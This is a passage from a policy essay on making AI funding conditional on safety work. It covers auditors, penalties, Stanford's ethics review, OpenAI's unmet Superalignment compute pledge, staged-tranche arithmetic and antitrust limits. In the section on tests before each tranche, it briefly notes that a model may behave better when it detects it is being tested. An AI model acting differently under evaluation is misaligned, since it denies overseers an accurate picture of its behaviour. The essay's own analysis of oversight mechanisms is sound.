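Choosing who checks the condition is harder. The recipient knows its own work best but gains from a favorable report. An investor may gain too, if the report raises the value of its shares. Elon Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Competitors have the skills and a reason to find faults, but also a reason to exaggerate them. A specialist auditor is usually a better choice, provided the funder picks it, the recipient cannot dismiss it, and the agreement gives it the right to see the records.

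A penalty deters a breach only if the recipient expects the funder to impose it. Suppose a developer would save $30 million by skipping its tests, and the funder could then withhold $100 million. If the developer sees a one-in-five chance of that happening, it expects to lose only $20 million and will skip the tests. An automatic deduction of $40 million would deter it better. The agreement should also allow time to correct an honest mistake, since a funder will hesitate to punish one.

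The parties should publish the text of the condition, the verifier's name, and whether the recipient met the terms, though they can withhold details that would help an attacker. Outsiders can then see whether the recipient broke the terms and whether the funder paid anyway.

### What a funder can require

The best-known proposal comes from *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. At OpenAI's rate of research spending in early 2026, a third would be about $2.9 billion a quarter. The proposal is easy to understand and would force a company to change its priorities. But nobody knows that a third is the right share, and "ethical use" includes work that many people would not count as safety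 research. Whoever adopted the proposal would also have to add a way to measure the spending and a penalty for falling short.

An investor could instead require safety tests before it pays each tranche. Staged payment is ordinary, and some developers have already promised to run repeated safety tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in the effective compute used to train it. Tests take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. They also find only the dangers that someone thought to test for, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

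A third option is to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this at once and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. The company has to give the evaluators space and staff time and trust them with its secrets. Both companies made the promise voluntarily, so they could presumably withdraw it, but an investor could make it binding by writing it into a financing agreement.

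Freedom to publish is a cheaper condition for most recipients. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies' scientists generally work under extensive confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. They cite Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. (Google described her departure as a resignation.)

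Researchers who have a right to publish can still leave a misleading record if they publish only good news. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on measures that had failed to reduce hate speech. A funder should therefore require researchers to list their planned studies at the start and publish the result of each. It can allow a company 30 days to remove security-sensitive details, but not to change the conclusions.

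The last kind of condition is a review of a project's risks before the funder releases any money. The US policy on dangerous life-science research does this for pathogens, and Stanford University does it for AI.

| Condition | Who proposes or uses it | Main cost to the recipient | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of spending | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | Less money for other research | Invites relabelling |
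| Tests before each tranche | Adapted from developers' own testing policies | Staff time and delay | Misses dangers that nobody tests for |
| Outside evaluators | Amodei; Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed | Office space, staff time, risk of leaks | The company may withdraw voluntary access |
| Freedom to publish | Academic critics of industry influence | Possible embarrassment | Researchers may not get the data they need |
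| Risk review before payment | Stanford; US life-science funders | Paperwork and some delay | Plans may change after the review |

For a large developer, access for evaluators seems the best condition to start with, since an investor can enforce the others only if someone can see what the company is doing. A university researcher with a small grant has less to hide and less time to spare, so a risk review and a right to publish will usually be enough.

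### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities have review boards for research on people. But under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, and many of them decline to review AI projects that involve no human subjects. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the Ethics and Society Review, which Stanford created to fill this gap. Researchers cannot receive a grant from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, until they complete the review.

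1. Applicants send a short statement with their proposal. It names the project's main risks to society, gives principles for reducing them, and explains how the research design follows those principles.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit as usual and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. A panel of academics reads the statements. A recent panel had members from nine fields, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and history.
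4. The panel may raise further risks, suggest collaborators or ask for changes, and it continues the exchange until it is satisfied.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute takes the final decision and releases the money.

For example, researchers might plan an AI system that helps universities prevent students from dropping out. The system could learn to concentrate on students who are easy to keep and neglect those most at risk. To reduce this risk, the researchers could bring in an expert on the education of marginalised groups and test whether the system works equally well for students from those groups.

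In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on all the large grants and on 29 percent of the small "seed" grants. In its comments on 35 seed grants, the issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, misuse of the research, and unrepresentative data. These concerns are broader than the dangers of the most advanced models, so the review would only partly satisfy a funder worried about loss of control over AI.

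Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. This is encouraging, given that the review delays funding. The follow-up interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme, which should have made it easier to answer frankly. But researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to be polite, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new paragraph to a new experiment. A better test would be to give independent readers the original and final plans, unlabelled, and ask which is safer.

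Stanford has kept the requirement. In a November 2024 submission for Stanford HAI, *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues drew on five years of experience to argue that the National Science Foundation should promote similar reflection in its grants. They also acknowledged administrative difficulties and changes to the process since 2020. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has supported CASBS, the Stanford behavioural science centre that helps to run the review, in expanding it. The review has therefore proved practical enough to last, but this does not show that it prevents harm.

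AI conferences also review ethics, but only when the research is finished. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted several papers on condition that their authors address ethical problems, and it rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023 the organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers that had been flagged for ethics. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of such reviews did not examine whether the reviews changed the research. Bernstein and colleagues prefer to start reviewing before researchers have settled on their data and methods, when changes are still easy to make.

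Stanford's review has a strong penalty, since a researcher who ignores it gets no grant. Its verification is weaker, because the exchange with researchers ends once the institute pays. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, warn that advance approval can become a "tick box" exercise and propose also checking projects afterwards. Stanford could hold back the last tenth of a grant until the researchers report whether they did what they promised.

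### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, mainly by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the problem over four years. OpenAI called the team its chief bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

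Less than a year later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the company reviewed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests.

The team published some work, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a shortage of compute stopped it from pursuing more ambitious ideas. Several sources said the problem worsened after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

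Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. According to Tech Brew's summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, the team's share of compute was about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

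Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both, so readers cannot judge how much each of them knew. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike supported part of their account under his own name, so it is reasonable to conclude that the team did not get 20 percent.

That doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. In July 2024 five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and what it was doing to meet it. OpenAI replied that it would honour it over multiple years (NDTV, 2024). Altman added that the 20 percent was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

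The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, because it mentioned other teams. But in it OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described work on the safety of existing models as separate from the new team's work. Altman's version was broader, so OpenAI could count research that the original pledge seemed to exclude.

The amount was just as unclear. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it was due 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the last. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the total at what OpenAI had in July 2023. If that was 100 units of compute a year and OpenAI's supply then doubled every year, it would have 800 units in the fourth year. Twenty units would be only 2.5 percent of that, and five units would be 0.6 percent. Many people understood the pledge as a fifth of everything OpenAI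 had, and even the senators left out "secured to date" when they asked about it.

The pledge named a purpose, a percentage and a period, but it had no method of measurement, outside verifier, penalty or duty to publish progress. It was also a promise to the public, so no funder could withhold a payment when the team did not get enough compute. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it has time to meet the pledge.

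A workable promise would have been only a few sentences longer. OpenAI could have promised the research 20 percent of the chip-hours available each quarter from the machines it had secured by July 2023. An auditor chosen by the board could have checked the job logs. Any missing hours could have been carried over and given priority on new machines. If OpenAI had published the result every quarter, outsiders would have learned of a shortfall in the autumn of 2023, while the team still existed.

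### A billion dollars in four tranches

Suppose an investor agrees to put $1 billion into an AI company. The investor will pay $250 million after each of four six-month periods if at least 20 percent of the company's research compute in that period went to safety. In the first period, the company uses 100 million chip-hours for research and reports 20 million of them as safety. Half of those 20 million went to studying whether models deceive their users. The other half went to training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made it less likely to give dangerous advice but also made it a better product.

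The table gives the result under three definitions of safety research, depending on who applies them.

| Definition | The company decides what qualifies | An outside auditor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Any research with a safety purpose | 20%; the investor pays | 20%; the investor pays |
| Half credit for work that also improves the product | Up to 20%; the investor may have to pay | 15%; the investor withholds payment |
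| No credit for work that also improves the product | Up to 20%; the investor may have to pay | 10%; the investor withholds payment |

The investor needs both a clear definition and an independent verifier to find out that only 10 million chip-hours went to research the company had no commercial reason to do. A good auditor makes no difference under the loosest definition, because the training did have a safety purpose. Even under the strictest definition, the company can report 20 percent if nobody checks its claim that better answers were not a product improvement.

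An investor that mainly wants fewer dangerous answers may not need the strict rule, because it may be happy to pay for training that also helps sales. In that case it should say so in the agreement, and perhaps set a higher percentage. If the parties leave the definition until the first report arrives, they will be arguing about it with $250 million at stake.

The definition of research matters too. The company could move 50 million chip-hours of capabilities research into a category called product development. Its 10 million undisputed hours would then be 20 percent of the remaining 50 million, even though it had done no more safety research. To prevent this, the agreement can set a minimum number of chip-hours for safety research as well as a percentage.

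Even an honest audit will be imprecise. If Dean and Larsen's 6 percent error means six percentage points of all compute, and research uses 68 percent of the total, as in their example, the error is nearly nine percentage points of research compute. The auditor could then barely distinguish a 10 percent share of research compute from a 20 percent share, and could not distinguish 15 percent from 20 without examining the disputed projects.

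An all-or-nothing payment makes the dispute worse. A company at 19 percent can gain $250 million by relabelling one more percentage point of its research. If the investor instead pays $12.5 million for each point up to 20, that gain falls to $12.5 million. The company in the example would receive $125 million under the strict definition, and the investor would find it easier to withhold half a tranche than a whole one.

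The company might also decide to comply. At $3 per chip-hour, moving another 10 million chip-hours to safety would take $30 million of compute from other research. That is worth doing for a $250 million payment, unless delaying a new model would cost the company much more.

The same offer would have little effect on the largest developers. At OpenAI's early 2026 rate of research spending, moving a tenth of it to safety would take about $1.7 billion from other research every six months, nearly seven times the value of one tranche. An investor with $1 billion could hardly buy that change, but might reasonably ask for evaluator access, which costs far less.

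After the fourth payment, the investor has no more money to withhold. It could delay part of that payment for a year, or negotiate a lasting right to see the compute figures. The company may refuse, particularly if another investor is waiting.

### Rival funders, weak enforcement and small recipients

If an investor's safety condition would cost a company $120 million and a rival offers the same money without it, the investor has to make its offer $120 million more attractive. It could pay more for its shares, pay sooner, or supply chips that are hard to get. Otherwise, the company will probably choose the rival, and the investor will have kept its money out of the project without increasing safety research.

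Some executives think safety conditions are unnecessary. Mark Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already face significant liability for harm and have every reason to train their models safely. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks market forces are enough. If they are right about a particular company, it would already be doing most of what the investor asks, and the condition would add little work beyond the paperwork. If a company refuses because the work would be too expensive, the investor has some evidence that market forces are not enough.

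Funders may also fail to enforce the conditions they obtain. Suppose an investor holds a $5 billion stake in a developer and can withhold a $250 million tranche if the developer breaks a safety condition. If news of the withheld tranche reduced the stake's value by 6 percent, the investor would lose $300 million on paper, more than the amount it withheld. A foundation has no shares to protect, but it may be reluctant to enforce a condition because it has publicly praised the recipient or fears that a good research team will close.

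An investor that would regret withholding money can leave the decision to others by putting the money in escrow. An independent agent then pays the company only when the auditor certifies that it has met the safety condition. The investor should also arrange in advance for withheld money to go to outside safety research, so that neither party gains from a breach. But investors who want to avoid a confrontation may never agree to these terms.

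A safety condition that a large company can easily afford could use up a small recipient's grant. A $200,000 audit is 0.02 percent of a $1 billion investment but all of a $200,000 grant. If every funder also requires a different form, a small nonprofit may spend more time reporting on safety than working on it.

Under Stanford's review, every applicant writes a short statement, but most holders of seed grants never have to revise their plans. A funder could apply this sensible compromise to audits by checking all the large recipients and a random few of the small ones. In deciding which projects to audit less often, the funder should consider what each project could do as well as the size of its grant, since a cheap project that modifies a powerful model may be more dangerous than an expensive one that studies the model's users.

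### When competitors or funders agree on terms

If several funders insist on the same condition, a company has fewer ways to raise money without accepting it. But an agreement among funders that removes those alternatives may also restrict competition. US antitrust law generally lets a company slow its own research but forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

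The plaintiffs' case relies largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, on the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object to what they call a "shortcut", in which competitors replace individual accountability with collective restraint, but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

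Public support for an idea is fairly weak evidence of an agreement to carry it out. None of the statements Huamani describes set a rate of progress, a starting date or a penalty for going faster. Hassabis said the details still needed work. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found private messages in which the companies agreed on such terms.

If an agreement were proved, the companies could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition, so the association could not justify restraining it by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An AI company could reply that safer models are better products, but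 a direct limit on the pace of research would look uncomfortably like the engineers' ban.

Investors face a similar risk when they act together. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in August 2025. The allegations have not been proven, but if a group of AI investors agreed to limit capabilities research at every company it owned, its lawyers would notice the resemblance.

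Some joint conditions carry much less antitrust risk than others. If ten investors agree that developers must let independent evaluators inspect their models, each developer can still compete on price, quality and speed. If the investors agree that no developer may use more than a certain amount of compute, they limit output directly. A common minimum share for safety research is in between, because a company could meet it by adding safety research or by cutting everything else. Investors can reduce the risk by publishing a model clause and leaving each firm to decide whether to use it. They should not share their bids or promise to boycott companies that refuse.

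Amodei anticipated the legal problem, and his essay asked the US government to help competitors discuss safety, or at least to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for a law or an exemption before starting. He is right about work that a company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators, but his point doesn't extend to a binding limit on several companies. A waiver seems unlikely soon, because President Trump has rejected the industry's calls for regulation. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask the government for rules or an exemption.

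A standards body might let funders use the same condition without negotiating it among themselves. Hassabis has proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The new body would develop tests for dangers to national security, and the industry would probably have to pay for it so that it could afford skilled staff and enough compute. An investor could then require a developer to pass those tests. But because developers would be paying for their own examiner, the body would need members from outside the companies and income that developers could not cut off after a bad result. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has similarly argued that a handful of companies should not control the whole effort to slow AI down.
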